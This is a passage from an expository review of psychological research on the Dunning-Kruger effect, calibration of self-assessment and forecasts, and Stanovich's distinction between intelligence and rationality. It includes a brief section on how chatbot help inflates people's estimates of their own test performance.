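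The effect that remains after removing measurement error could still be regression to the mean. McIntosh and Della Sala (2022), in *Overconfident defenders of the Dunning-Kruger effect*, use the example of height and weight. Both can be measured almost perfectly, but the tallest people are still less exceptional in weight than in height because the two are imperfectly correlated. Similarly, even with a perfect test of ability, low scorers would still overestimate themselves if people in general are poor at rating themselves. Researchers therefore need a different kind of test to show that less able people have less self-insight.

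### Tests on self-assessed intelligence

The correlation of 0.3 in the example is realistic for intelligence. Patzl, Oberleiter and Pietschnig (2024), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, combined 115 samples totalling 36,833 people and found an average correlation of 0.30 between self-assessed and tested intelligence (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.33). The correlation was somewhat higher for numerical ability than for verbal, spatial or general ability, and higher for students than for the general public. More intelligent people tend to rate themselves as more intelligent, but the relationship is weak. The correlation can't show whether people rate themselves too high, since it would be the same if everyone added 20 points to their estimate of their own IQ.

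Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact*, proposed two tests that neither regression to the mean nor general optimism should distort. Both start with a line that predicts self-rated intelligence from measured intelligence. One test checks whether the line bends, and the other checks whether people scatter more widely around one end of it. Regression to the mean flattens the line and optimism raises it, but neither should cause a bend or uneven scatter.

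If less intelligent people know their own intelligence less well, their self-ratings should scatter more widely around the regression line than those of more intelligent people. Statisticians call this unequal scatter heteroscedasticity. They can check for it with the Glejser test, which correlates each person's distance from the line, whether above or below, with their measured intelligence. A Dunning-Kruger effect should produce a negative correlation.

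The other test, nonlinear regression, checks whether a curve fits the data better than a straight line. If more intelligent people judge their own ability more accurately, self-ratings should hardly change with IQ at the low end and rise more steeply at the high end, so the curve should bend upwards.

Gignac and Zajenkowski gave 929 members of the public an intelligence test, Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, and asked them to rate their own intelligence on a 25-column scale. The line relating self-ratings to test scores was essentially straight. The Glejser correlation, which measures whether self-ratings scatter more or less widely around that line as scores rise, was −0.05 and not statistically significant. With a sample this large, a true correlation much stronger than about −0.11 is unlikely.

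Hiller (2023), in *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, objects to how Gignac and Zajenkowski converted the 25 columns into IQ points. They assigned equal steps of five points, from 40 to 160, so someone who marked column 20 got a self-rated IQ of 135, at the 99th percentile. Hiller suspects that such a person means they are in roughly the top fifth, with an IQ of about 112. If so, the conversion would hide overestimates among low scorers and inflate them among high scorers.

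This may matter less than it seems, because the Glejser test uses distances from the fitted line, and shrinking all the steps by the same factor would not change its result. Hiller's conversion could change the result only because its steps are uneven, from about 1.5 IQ points in the middle to 7.5 at either end. He acknowledges that he has not shown the original conversion to be wrong, and recommends rerunning both tests on the recoded data. He has a similar worry about the 2023 replication by Curtis Dunkel, Joseph Nedelec and Dimitri van der Linden, which combined answers to two short questions about intelligence and rescaled them to look like IQs. Dunkel told Hiller that it would have been easier and more valid not to transform the answers.

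Hofer, Mraulak and colleagues (2022), in *Less-Intelligent and Unaware?*, avoided much of this problem by showing 281 people, mostly students, the bell curve of IQs before asking them to estimate their own. Sorting people into quarters produced apparent Dunning-Kruger effects for general, verbal and spatial intelligence. The newer tests gave some support only for verbal intelligence, the ability measured least reliably. The sample was small for detecting unequal scatter, so the lack of support for the other effects is weak evidence against them.

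By contrast, in *Revisiting the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, Adamecz, Ilieva and Shure (2025) found a Dunning-Kruger effect when they repeated the analyses of Gignac and Zajenkowski and of Dunkel and colleagues on nationally representative data from a British birth cohort. They combined 18 ability tests taken at ages 5, 10 and 16, and compared the combined score with what the children had said at 10 and 16 about their school performance and cleverness. Boys rated themselves higher relative to their ability than girls did, but the effect did not differ by gender. A large online study by Clearer Thinking, an organisation that publishes tests and tools for better reasoning, also found the effect with both newer methods, though it doubts that all the results reflect what Kruger and Dunning had in mind.

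With 18 tests, luck on any one of them can't account for much of the British result. But a child's opinion of her school performance depends partly on what teachers and parents tell her. If schools praise weak pupils more vaguely than strong ones, weak pupils will know less about where they stand even if they notice their own mistakes equally well. So when the newer tests detect a difference in how well people know their intelligence, they can't identify its cause.

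### A model of how people estimate their scores

Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021), in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect*, tried to identify the cause by modelling how a reasonable person would estimate her own score. In their model, she starts with a prior belief about her ability at this kind of task. As she works, she judges whether each answer is right, and each judgement is wrong with probability ε, her error rate. She then combines her prior belief with these judgements using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence.

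Leaving aside lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions, if she has a chance p of answering correctly, the chance that she believes her answer is right is

(1 − ε) × p + ε × (1 − p).

If people misjudge whether their answers are right 40% of the time, someone who gets 25% of the questions right will believe she got 45% right, and someone who gets 75% right will believe she got 55% right. A 50-point difference in performance becomes a 10-point difference in impressions. At an error rate of 50%, both will believe they got half the questions right, so their impressions will tell us nothing about their performance.

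As in Moore and Healy's account of the hard-easy effect, people base their self-estimates partly on their prior beliefs, so low scorers overestimate themselves and high scorers underestimate themselves even if they make no errors in judging their answers. A more optimistic prior raises all the estimates, and a higher error rate makes them depend less on the score. The Dunning-Kruger pattern can therefore appear even if low scorers judge their answers as accurately as high scorers do.

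Jansen and colleagues compared a version of the model in which everyone has the same error rate with a version in which the error rate falls as the score rises. They recruited about 4,000 people online for each of two studies, one on grammar and one on logic, and used Kruger and Dunning's questions where these were still available. On average, the 3,515 people left in the grammar study after exclusions got 10.2 of 20 questions right and estimated that they had got 12.5. The 3,543 left in the logic study got 9.5 right and estimated 10.9.

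| | Same error rate for everyone | Error rate that depends on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 0.40 | from 0.45 (none right) to 0.35 (all right) |
| Logical reasoning | 0.45 | from 0.50 (none right) to 0.35 (all right) |

The version with varying error rates fitted significantly better in both studies, which supports Kruger and Dunning. It is less clear how much of the pattern the varying error rates explain. McIntosh and Della Sala say they explain only a small part, at the extreme ends of the range. When Jansen and colleagues plotted the data by quarters, as Kruger and Dunning had, the two versions' predictions were nearly indistinguishable. Varying the error rate reduced the total squared prediction error by only 1.0% for grammar and 1.6% for logic. Those percentages somewhat understate its importance, because much of the total error comes from differences among people with the same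 score, which neither version is designed to predict.

Gignac (2024), in *Rethinking the Dunning-Kruger effect*, estimated the size of the effect more directly, in what appear to be the same two samples. He compared a straight line with a flexible curve that can follow bends in the data. Low scorers overestimated themselves by at most 7 to 9 percentile points more than the straight line predicted. Only about 0.2% of participants showed this extra overestimation, and all of them scored no better than someone who guessed every answer. Among people who are guessing, a higher score is mostly luck, so their self-estimates should not rise with it. This could flatten the curve at the low end even if low scorers have no special lack of insight.

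Another weakness is that Jansen and colleagues used people's estimates of their total score to infer how often they misjudged individual answers, without asking which answers they thought were right. The model also can't distinguish frequent misjudgments from a strong prior belief about one's ability. Someone who notices her mistakes but is convinced she is good at grammar would give much the same estimate as someone who doesn't notice them.

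McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Skill and self-knowledge*, measured these things separately. They gave 151 university students and graduates 48 matrix puzzles to measure their skill, then another 90 on which they also rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 4. Participants then estimated their overall score and rank. Using different puzzles to measure skill kept luck on the first set from affecting the overestimation scores.

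People who solved more puzzles were also better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, which fits the dual burden. But someone who barely understands a puzzle has little information from which to judge her answer, so McIntosh and colleagues also calculated metacognitive efficiency, or how much of the information available for solving the puzzles people also used to judge their answers. Efficiency was unrelated to performance. Poor performers were also, appropriately, less confident on average than good performers.

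McIntosh and colleagues then found that performance accounted for almost all of the Dunning-Kruger pattern, and that the measures of metacognition did not drive it. This is the most direct evidence against the dual burden as an explanation of the pattern, because the study tested each step of the argument in the same people. However, the participants had all been to university, so the study provides little evidence about people of very low ability, among whom any remaining effect seems most likely.

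### The claim that the most able are the most overconfident

In *Talking the talk, not walking the walk*, Dawson and de Meza (2026) go further and argue that overconfidence is a credible signal of ability. In an article for general readers, *Why overconfidence so often leads to success in life*, they describe reanalysing data from several thousand participants in a replication of the original studies. They began by grouping participants by the score they expected instead of the score they got.

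In the imaginary group from the regression example, who appears to overestimate themselves depends on whether people are sorted by score or by self-rating. When the same people are sorted by self-rating, the top quarter rates itself at 1.67 on average but scores only 0.38, so it overestimates itself by 1.29 standard deviations. The bottom quarter rates itself at −0.87 and scores −0.38, so it underestimates itself. Neither way of sorting shows who has more self-insight.

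Dawson and de Meza corrected for noise in both people's scores and their estimates of their own performance. They report that people with high expectations performed better and were more overconfident. The University of Bath, where Dawson works, announced this as a reversal of the Dunning-Kruger effect, with the most able people showing the most overconfidence.

The answer depends on how much noise one assumes in each measure. Dawson and de Meza say their method treats randomness in scores and predictions equally. If both contain the same amount of noise, the measure that varies more between people also reflects larger real differences. In the studies by Jansen and colleagues, people's estimates of their scores varied more than the scores themselves, with standard deviations of 3.9 against 3.4 for grammar and 4.1 against 3.6 for logic. Assuming equal noise, each extra point of true ability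 therefore goes with more than one extra point of self-belief, so overconfidence rises with ability.

The assumption is open to doubt. Some people are persistently more confident than others even on tasks where nobody knows how they did, as Binnendyk and Pennycook's blurred images showed. Such differences make estimates vary more without having anything to do with ability. If one corrects only for noise in the test, the predicted rise in self-rating for each point of true ability is

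correlation × (spread of self-ratings ÷ spread of scores) ÷ reliability of the test.

If self-ratings and IQ scores have equal spreads and a correlation of 0.30, and the IQ test has a reliability of 0.9, self-ratings would rise by only about 0.33 points for each point of intelligence. Less intelligent people would therefore still overestimate themselves more on average. This pattern would reverse only if the test's reliability were below 0.30, far worse than that of any respectable IQ test. A reversal is thus a serious possibility for short quizzes that involve a lot of luck, but much less plausible for intelligence.

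Dawson and de Meza's explanation doesn't depend on that reanalysis. The biologist Robert Trivers argued that people deceive themselves because sincere boasts are more convincing than lies. Dawson and de Meza ask why anyone would believe even a sincere boast if everyone knows that people overrate themselves. They answer by analogy with the peacock's tail, which is such a burden that only a healthy bird can carry a large one.

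Excessive self-belief leads to bad decisions, but it harms able people less. A novice driver who is certain of his skill will probably crash, while a near-expert who is just as certain probably won't. Able people also gain more from self-belief, since confidence may get someone a job but how well she does in it depends on her ability. Able people can therefore be more confident at less risk, which makes confidence some evidence of ability. Once listeners expect some exaggeration, anyone who is merely accurate about herself will seem worse than she is, so everyone's self-belief drifts upwards. Dawson and de Meza add that loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains, limits the damage by making people act cautiously. This caution is mostly hidden, so it doesn't weaken the impression their confidence makes.

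If this theory is right, greater ability could make people less humble about themselves because overrating themselves harms them less, not because they see their limits less clearly. But if people evolved to overrate themselves, it is odd that Moore and Healy's students slightly underestimated their scores on easy quizzes. The theory is also about belief in one's own ability, so it doesn't predict how sure a clever person will be that a particular answer is right.

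### Dunning's replies and what survives

Dunning (2022), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents*, replied to an earlier version of the claim that the effect is an artefact. He correctly pointed out that the pattern remains when researchers sort people by a separate measure of skill, as Feld and colleagues did, or correct for unreliable tests. This rules out luck on a single test as the whole explanation, but not regression caused by people's generally poor knowledge of themselves, which is the more important part of the objection.

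Dunning also cites evidence that doesn't rely on sorting people by score. In a class of 95 medical students learning to resuscitate patients, 36 failed the assessment. Only three of them realised it before watching a video of their performance, and 17 did afterwards. But most of the class passed, so a student with no idea how she had done would reasonably guess that she had passed too. If every student guessed this way, only those who failed would be wrong, even though they had no less insight than the rest. The result after the video is stronger evidence of poor insight, because 19 students still didn't recognise their failure after watching themselves.

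Dunning's best example is of people who apply a wrong rule. Asked what £100 will be worth after 20 years at 5% compound interest, some people answer £200, because they add £5 a year. The correct answer is £265. People who use the wrong rule are confident, while those with no rule tend to know that they don't know. Dunning reports that the effect is strongest where people have such systematic misconceptions. McIntosh and Della Sala accept that overconfidence can have a psychological cause in cases like this. This explanation also fits the Wason experiment, in which students learned the right rule in ten minutes of instruction and their self-estimates immediately became more accurate.

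Dunning argues that the pattern is real whatever causes it. Among more than 1,100 medical students on an obstetrics and gynaecology course, those who got a D+ or lower in the final exam had expected a B− on average. That gap would matter to their future patients even if regression explained it. McIntosh and Della Sala agree that the pattern is strong and object only to treating it as evidence for the dual burden.

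Low scorers do overestimate themselves, often by a lot, and anyone who relies on self-assessment should expect this. Learning a skill also helps people recognise their mistakes in it. But there is little evidence that most of the pattern is caused by a special inability among the unskilled to see their own incompetence. The popular belief that the least competent people are the most confident is wrong, even in Kruger and Dunning's own data. The evidence is mixed on whether less intelligent people judge their own intelligence less accurately, and any difference is probably small across most of the range. A general self-rating is also a crude measure of self-knowledge, because someone who badly misjudges her IQ may still know quite well which of her answers to doubt.

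## Whether more able people make better calibrated judgments

To test fairly whether more able people judge their own answers and forecasts better, researchers need to measure ability on one task, then check people's confidence on a different task or against an outside standard. Otherwise, a lucky guess could affect both scores.

For *The Role of Individual Differences in the Accuracy of Confidence Judgments*, Pallier, Wilkinson and colleagues (2002) gave 520 US Air Force recruits tests of vocabulary, general knowledge, visualization and abstract reasoning, each in a multiple-choice and an open-ended version. The recruits marked their confidence after every item. Pallier and colleagues then combined the four tests in each format and correlated accuracy with overconfidence scores.

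| Overconfidence measured on | Correlation with accuracy on the same tests | Correlation with accuracy on the other format |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice tests | −0.46 | −0.23 |
| Open-ended tests | −0.23 | −0.13 |

Using separate tests roughly halved the correlation. Some of that drop was expected, because accuracy in the two formats correlated at only 0.70. That alone would produce correlations of about −0.32 and −0.16, so shared luck probably accounts for the rest of the drop.

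The more able recruits were slightly less overconfident. Overconfidence was more strongly related to recruits' general level of confidence, since confidence in one format had correlations of 0.55 and 0.35 with overconfidence in the other. Because the average recruit was overconfident on all eight tests, less overconfidence meant better calibration for most of them. On multiple-choice vocabulary, for example, recruits were 64% confident and got 41% right.

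Even these small correlations may overstate the effect of ability on calibration. Measuring the two with separate vocabulary tests removes shared luck but not the hard-easy effect, because a recruit who knows many words finds both tests easier. In *Do You Know What You Don't Know?*, Dentakos (2019) measured intellectual ability and working memory separately from three quizzes on general knowledge, financial calculation and probability. Ability predicted both calibration and discrimination, but the same doubt applies because more able people presumably also found the quizzes easier.

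### Forecasting one's own life span

An outside standard avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on anyone's quiz score. Dawson (2025), in *IQ, Genes, and Miscalibrated Expectations*, used a nationally representative sample of 3,946 English adults over 50. According to PsyPost's *People with higher intelligence make more accurate predictions about their lifespan*, interviewers repeatedly asked them between 2002 and 2019 how likely they were to live to a certain age, such as 75 or 85. Dawson compared the answers with official life tables, which give the average odds of survival at each age.

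People with higher IQs made substantially smaller errors, and their answers were less erratic. The University of Bath's *New IQ research shows why smarter people make better decisions* (2025) reports that people in the lowest 2.5% of IQ made errors more than twice as large as those of people in the highest 2.5%. These groups are far apart, with average IQs of roughly 65 and 135. If errors shrink by a constant proportion as IQ rises, a doubling across that gap means that someone with an IQ 15 points higher makes errors about 14% smaller.

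A link like this could have many causes. Illness in old age, for instance, might lower test scores and muddle people's forecasts. Dawson therefore used Mendelian randomization, a method that treats the inheritance of genes as a natural experiment. Which of a parent's two copies of a gene a child receives is a matter of chance. If certain variants raise IQ, and people who carry more of them also make smaller forecast errors, IQ may be what reduces the errors. The estimate is a ratio:

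effect of IQ on error = (difference in error between carriers and others) ÷ (difference in IQ between carriers and others).

Suppose people with many genetic variants linked to higher IQ have IQs 3 points higher than people with few, and their error is 0.6 percentage points smaller. Each IQ point would then reduce the error by 0.2 percentage points. Dawson reports that the genetic analysis confirmed the main result, as did one using variants linked to educational attainment.

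The method works only if the variants predict IQ, if carriers don't differ from other people in some unrelated way, and if the variants affect forecasts through IQ alone. The second assumption is doubtful for people from different families. A child with many of these variants probably has parents who carry them too, and who may have talked more about money and health at home. Comparing siblings would remove most of this difference, but Dawson's sample came from the general population.

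The last assumption is the hardest to defend. Genes that help people do well on IQ tests may also make them more persistent or healthier. Dawson acknowledges that the education-linked variants reflect non-cognitive traits as well as IQ. People with these variants also tend to stay in school longer, where they may learn to handle percentages. The genetic results still rule out some explanations, since an illness at 70 cannot change the genes someone was born with. They support a causal role for intelligence or something that accompanies it from early in life, but they don't establish which.

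### Whether a life table is the right standard

More fundamentally, life tables don't give a person's true odds. If the table gives a woman a 60% chance of reaching 85, but she smokes heavily, has heart disease and says 35%, Dawson's measure would put her 25 points off, though she may be exactly right. Poor health is more common among people with low IQs, so they would more often appear wrong when they knew something the table leaves out. Someone who repeated the official figure would score perfectly even if she ignored her own diagnosis.

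Dawson controlled for health, lifestyle and genetic longevity, which answers much of the objection, but such controls are never complete because people know things about their bodies that surveys don't cover. *Deadly Mistakes* provides a better answer by comparing expectations with actual deaths instead of life tables. It follows participants in the US Health and Retirement Study over eight waves and reports that less educated people's expectations predicted their deaths less accurately, largely because of lower cognitive functioning. Less educated people were also less likely to lower their expectations after learning of new risks. Cognitive functioning late in life partly reflects decline rather than lifelong intelligence, but given this result, the tables are unlikely to explain all of Dawson's finding.

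Grevenbrock and colleagues (2020), in *Cognition, Optimism and the Formation of Age-Dependent Survival Beliefs*, fitted a curve suggesting that people overstate small chances of survival and understate large ones, so their answers cluster towards the middle. As people age, what the paper calls cognitive weakness explains more of the gap between believed and objective odds, and optimism explains less. More accurate people aren't necessarily humbler, because someone whose answers drift towards the middle may find percentages difficult rather than be vain about her health.

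### Expectations about money

In *Looking on the (B)right Side of Life*, Dawson (2023) examined the financial forecasts of 36,312 people in a British survey. Every year they said whether they expected to be financially better off, worse off or about the same a year later. Dawson compared their answers with the change in their household income, treating anything within 5% as "about the same". Five short tests of memory, verbal fluency and reasoning with numbers measured their ability.

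Dawson compared people two standard deviations below average ability with people two above it, after adjusting for income, education and other circumstances. The less able group was too optimistic 41% of the time, compared with 30% for the more able group. But the more able group was right only about six percentage points more often, because it was also too pessimistic about five points more often. Its chance of the most extreme pessimistic error, expecting to be worse off and ending up better off, was 53% higher.

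Higher ability was associated with greater accuracy, but more clearly with a shift from optimism to pessimism. Dawson suggests that intelligent people are better able to override a natural tendency to expect good things. The statistical adjustment may also explain part of the shift. Before the adjustment, the correlation between ability and accuracy was only 0.03, and more able people made very slightly fewer overly optimistic and overly pessimistic errors.

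Adjusting for income made sense because people with high incomes one year tend to score higher on ability tests, and their incomes often fall the next year, which makes their forecasts look too optimistic. However, if two people earn the same this year, the more able one may be more likely to be having a bad year or starting a rising career. Her income will then tend to beat a forecast of "about the same", and she will count as a pessimist in the study.

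The three possible answers are also crude. About 63% of forecasts were "about the same", but only 23% of incomes changed by 5% or less. Dawson tried several other cut-offs and got similar results, but we can't tell from any cut-off how sure people were. The study is good evidence that less able people are too optimistic about their finances, but weaker evidence about their calibration.

### Forecasting world events

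The Good Judgment Project came closest to the ideal design. Its volunteers took ability tests, then put probabilities on events that nobody could influence or look up, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device by a given date. An American intelligence research agency chose the questions. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) analysed more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 people made about 199 events over two years. They measured accuracy with Brier scores, adjusted for the difficulty of each question. The table reverses the signs so that a positive correlation means greater accuracy.

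| Predictor | Correlation with accuracy | Assigned at random? |
|---|---|---|
| Revising forecasts more often | 0.49 | No |
| Working in a team | 0.30 | Yes |
| Spending longer on a question | 0.30 | No |
| Intelligence | 0.22 | No |
| Political knowledge | 0.22 | No |
| Training in probabilistic reasoning | 0.17 | Yes |
| Actively open-minded thinking | 0.10 | No |

Intelligence, knowledge and open-mindedness together had a correlation of 0.31 with accuracy and explained about 10% of the differences in accuracy between forecasters. Training and teamwork together explained about 12%, and the two measures of effort explained 29%. All seven predictors together explained 41%. A manager who wanted accurate forecasts would therefore learn more from watching how people worked than from testing them. Training people and putting them in teams could help about as much as knowing their test scores.

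The strong result for revising forecasts needs some care because each forecaster's score was an average over the days a question stayed open, so anyone who kept up with the news gained as the outcome became more obvious. When Mellers and colleagues analysed only first forecasts, the benefit of revising disappeared, as expected, but the link with intelligence remained. Intelligence helped with first forecasts, and it also helped indirectly because more intelligent people revised more often.

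The correlation of 0.22 probably understates the link in the general population, for two reasons. First, the forecasters were unusually able. They averaged 2.10 out of 3 on a short test that requires people to resist a tempting wrong answer, nearly the same as students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. If their intelligence varied two thirds as much as the population's, correcting for that would raise the correlation to about 0.32. Second, the more intelligent forecasters' advantage shrank with practice. Scores on Raven's matrices correlated at 0.22 with accuracy on the first 50 questions but only 0.10 on the last 50.

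Open-mindedness contributed surprisingly little to forecasting accuracy, given that it comes close to a definition of good forecasting. It had no statistically significant effect once Mellers and colleagues controlled for intelligence, knowledge, training and teamwork, though it had a small effect in a fuller model. The volunteers averaged 5.9 on a seven-point scale of open-mindedness, so few of them were closed-minded enough to show how much closed-mindedness harms forecasting.

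The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination, and Mellers and colleagues did not report the two separately. More intelligent forecasters may have been better at matching their probabilities to how often events happened, or only at telling likely events from unlikely ones.

### Predicting what one will remember

Research on memory separates calibration from discrimination, the ability to tell which items one will remember, and more able people are slightly worse at discrimination. In a typical experiment, people study pairs of words, state after each pair how likely they are to remember it, and then take a test. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Good Learners Are Poor Monitors*, collected data from 13 such studies, with 43 effects and 2,406 people. They measured discrimination with the gamma correlation between each person's predictions and later recall. People who recalled more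 discriminated slightly worse (r = −0.10, 95% confidence interval −0.15 to −0.05), and 31 of the 43 effects were negative.

Hu and colleagues left out multiple-choice tests because lucky guesses can make people who know less seem worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. This problem also casts doubt on Dentakos's positive result. Suppose two people answer 100 questions with four options each, and both know exactly which answers they know. The first person knows 80 and guesses the other 20, getting 5 of them right. The second knows 20 and guesses 80, getting 20 of them right. If their confidence varies a little at random among the guesses, the first person's gamma will be about 0.94 and the second's about 0.50. The second person has just as much insight but makes more lucky guesses, each of which looks like a failure to recognise a right answer. Dentakos's quizzes had four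 options per question, so the more able participants may have seemed to discriminate better only because they guessed less.

Recall tests largely avoid this, because hardly anyone can guess the translation of a Swahili word. Hu and colleagues also used a simulation to confirm that measuring both ability and discrimination with the same recall scores would not create a negative correlation. Good learners did not use a narrower range of predictions, which would have made their gammas less reliable.

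They favour the explanation that good learners are underconfident about difficult material. Consider a weak learner who recalls 60% of the words she expected to remember and 20% of those she expected to forget. Her gamma is 0.71. A strong learner recalls 90% and 70%, so his gamma is only 0.59. He remembers more of both kinds of word, but his predictions separate remembered from forgotten words less well because he remembers so many that he expected to forget. In the pooled data, this effect outweighed what good learners gained by remembering more of the words they expected to remember.

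This locates the effect more than it explains it, since the number of "forgotten" words someone recalls is one of the two quantities used to calculate gamma. It doesn't show why good learners fail to foresee their success. Hu and colleagues mention that these learners may put their effort into learning and have less attention left for monitoring it.

Two further experiments tested the finding directly. In one, 102 students at a vocational college in Tianjin studied 30 paintings and answered questions about them, which gave a separate measure of learning ability. They also studied 20 Swahili words with Chinese translations and predicted which ones they would remember. Students who learned more about the paintings tended to be worse at discriminating between words they would remember and words they would forget (r = −0.23). In the other experiment, which was preregistered, 481 participants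 studied 30 word pairs and made predictions on a scale from 0 to 100. The correlation was −0.27, but this experiment measured learning and discrimination on the same words.

Only the experiment with the paintings fully separates the two measurements, and its confidence interval runs from about −0.41 to −0.04. "Learning ability" here is also far from general intelligence. Students' scores on the paintings and the words correlated at just 0.24, so a score on either task is a poor guide to how someone would do on an IQ test. The results are fairly convincing evidence that people who memorise well don't judge their memories better, but much weaker evidence that intelligent people judge theirs worse.

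### Better scores from a chatbot

Performance can also rise without any change in a person's own ability. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) had 246 people solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test with help from ChatGPT, which they had to message at least once per problem. They scored about three points higher than the unaided people in Jansen and colleagues' logic study, but overestimated their scores by about four points, compared with 1.4 in Jansen's study.

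In a second experiment, with 452 people, Fernandes and colleagues recruited their own unaided comparison group, paid participants for accurate self-assessment, and found the same pattern. People who knew more about the technology were more confident and less accurate about their scores. The Dunning-Kruger pattern disappeared among chatbot users, mostly because good and bad performers alike overestimated themselves.

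Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* reports that most users rarely sent more than one message per problem, and often just pasted in the question and accepted the answer. Someone who copies an answer doesn't notice where she would have got stuck, so her estimate of how well she did depends mainly on how far she trusts the chatbot. This fits the idea that people learn how well they did partly from doing the work. A higher score obtained another way need not make them better at judging their own performance.

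The effect may not last after people stop using the tool. *Designing Against Deskilling (2026)*, an experiment with 704 people, found no significant difference between those who had used a chatbot and those who had worked without one in how well they predicted their scores on a later six-question test. Both groups slightly underestimated their scores, and their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones about equally well. Performing better with a chatbot's help is also a poor model of intelligence, because an intelligent person does the reasoning that the chatbot's users skipped.

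### Why the results differ

Ability helps most when the judgment itself requires it. A woman estimating her chance of reaching 85 needs to know roughly how long people live and how to turn that into a percentage. Forecasting an election requires finding and combining evidence. Neither task requires much insight into one's own mind, so better forecasts from more able people are weak evidence that they know themselves better.

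People's confidence in their test answers also depends on how confident they generally are. Pallier and colleagues found that the recruits' confidence on one set of tests predicted their overconfidence on another set better than ability did. A clever person can still be habitually too sure, and the small remaining advantage of more able people may come partly from finding the tests easier.

Discrimination seems to depend on when people make the judgment. After solving a puzzle, people can check the solution with the same skill that produced it, as the better solvers in McIntosh and colleagues' study seem to have done. People predicting what they will remember have no answer to check yet, and even good learners may not foresee their later success.

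Hu and colleagues' data show that these outcomes can diverge widely in the same people. In the experiment with the paintings, the quarter of students who recalled the fewest words overestimated their recall by 42 percentage points, while the top quarter underestimated theirs by 8. Yet weaker learners were better at predicting which words they would remember. In a class, weak students would be more likely to be shocked by their marks, while strong students would be more likely to spend time revising words they already know.

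The same distinction explains why Dawson's 2025 study need not conflict with Dawson and de Meza's claim in 2026 that the most able people are the most overconfident. The 2025 study measured how large people's errors were in either direction, including random ones. The later work tried to remove random error and measure only how far people lean towards thinking too well of themselves. The two are related by

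average squared error = (average lean)² + (scatter)².

Suppose Dan's estimates are correct on average but scatter by 20 points, while Eva's are 6 points too high on average and scatter by 8. The typical error, measured as the square root of the average squared error, is 20 points for Dan and 10 for Eva. Eva is twice as accurate by this measure but also more overconfident. The two projects also asked about different beliefs, since one asked about living to 85, which is not a test of skill.

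The 2023 study of finances is harder to reconcile with the later claim, because it measured whether people erred towards optimism or pessimism as well as how accurate they were, and more able people leaned towards pessimism. Income depends partly on ability, so people who overrate their ability might be expected to overrate their prospects too. They may not, if Dawson and de Meza are right that caution about losses offsets much of people's self-belief. But then the financial forecasts of the most able should show little caution or self-belief, and instead they were too pessimistic more often than those of the least able.

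## How intelligence can come apart from rational thinking

People who can work out the right answer may still get a question wrong because they never doubt the first answer that comes to mind. Keith Stanovich built a theory of rational thinking around this possibility. Psychologists call beliefs rational when they fit the evidence and actions rational when they serve a person's goals, and Stanovich and West count overconfidence as a failure of rational belief. If the theory is right, intelligence helps people correct mistakes they already suspect much more than it helps them suspect that they have made one.

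### Where the idea of dysrationalia came from

Stanovich (1993), in *Dysrationalia*, proposed a new learning disability, the inability to think and behave rationally despite adequate intelligence. At the time, specialists commonly defined learning disabilities by a gap between a child's IQ and a skill such as reading. Stanovich pointed out that IQ tests sample only a small part of thinking, so under this definition anyone can create a new disability by picking a skill the tests leave out. He proposed dysrationalia to demonstrate this and to make specialists think harder about the role of IQ in their definitions. Kenneth Kavale, a researcher in special education, thought "thinking disorder" would be a better label, because poor rationality doesn't directly affect schoolwork.

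Stanovich later wrote in Scientific American that he also wanted the term to draw attention to the large part of mental life that IQ tests don't assess. Other critics of the tests, such as Howard Gardner and Robert Sternberg, have argued for additional kinds of intelligence. Stanovich thinks this backfires, because people associate intelligence so closely with IQ that praising intelligence makes IQ seem more important too. He prefers to use "intelligence" for what the tests measure and to treat rationality as a separate quality that matters at least as much.

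Intelligence and rationality are imperfectly correlated, so any theory would predict that some intelligent people reason badly. This mismatch is called dysrationalia, and learning how common it is and what causes it is more informative than showing that it exists.

### Why people keep a wrong answer

In Stanovich's model, many mental processes run automatically and supply a default answer with little effort. He calls people "cognitive misers" because they rely on these processes whenever they can, even when slower thinking would be more accurate.

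To replace a default answer, a person must first suspect that it could be wrong, a disposition Stanovich assigns to the "reflective mind". She must then hold the default back while she works out an alternative. This takes attention and working memory, which he assigns to the "algorithmic mind". She also needs the right rules, such as those of probability or logic, which he calls "mindware", David Perkins's term. The handbook chapter *Intelligence and Rationality* (2012) argues that differences in intelligence are mostly differences in the algorithmic mind, and that IQ tests largely fail to measure the reflective mind.

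In a well-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? If the ball costs b, then b + (b + 1.00) = 1.10, so b is 5 cents. Many people immediately think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The table shows several ways people can fail to reach the right answer.

| What goes wrong | What happens on this problem | Would an IQ test pick it up? |
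|---|---|---|
| No suspicion | He says 10 cents and moves on, though he could easily do the algebra | Mostly not |
| A careless check | She stops to check, but only repeats the subtraction 1.10 − 1.00 | Mostly not |
| Too little capacity | He compares the two prices, loses track of which figure is the difference, and falls back on 10 cents | Yes |
| A missing rule | She sees that 10 cents can't be right but doesn't know how to find the price that is | Partly, because schooling and IQ go together |
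| A wrong rule | He has learned to subtract whenever he reads "more than", and does so with care | Partly |

Only the person in the fourth row realizes that she doesn't know the answer. The other four may all feel sure that it is 10 cents, and a low score on the problem doesn't show why each of them got it wrong.

This problem comes from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of questions with tempting wrong answers. Toplak, West and Stanovich found in *The Cognitive Reflection Test as a predictor of performance on heuristics-and-biases tasks* that scores on the test predicted performance on other reasoning problems, even after they controlled for their other measures of individual differences. They conjecture that the test measures miserliness, which intelligence tests don't assess. But the questions also require arithmetic, so some of the extra predictive power may come from skill with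 numbers. Klaczynski (2014) reported in *Heuristics and biases* that numeracy, general ability and reflectiveness interacted in predicting correct answers among 216 undergraduates. This fits the model, in which knowing a rule helps little if a person never stops to apply it.

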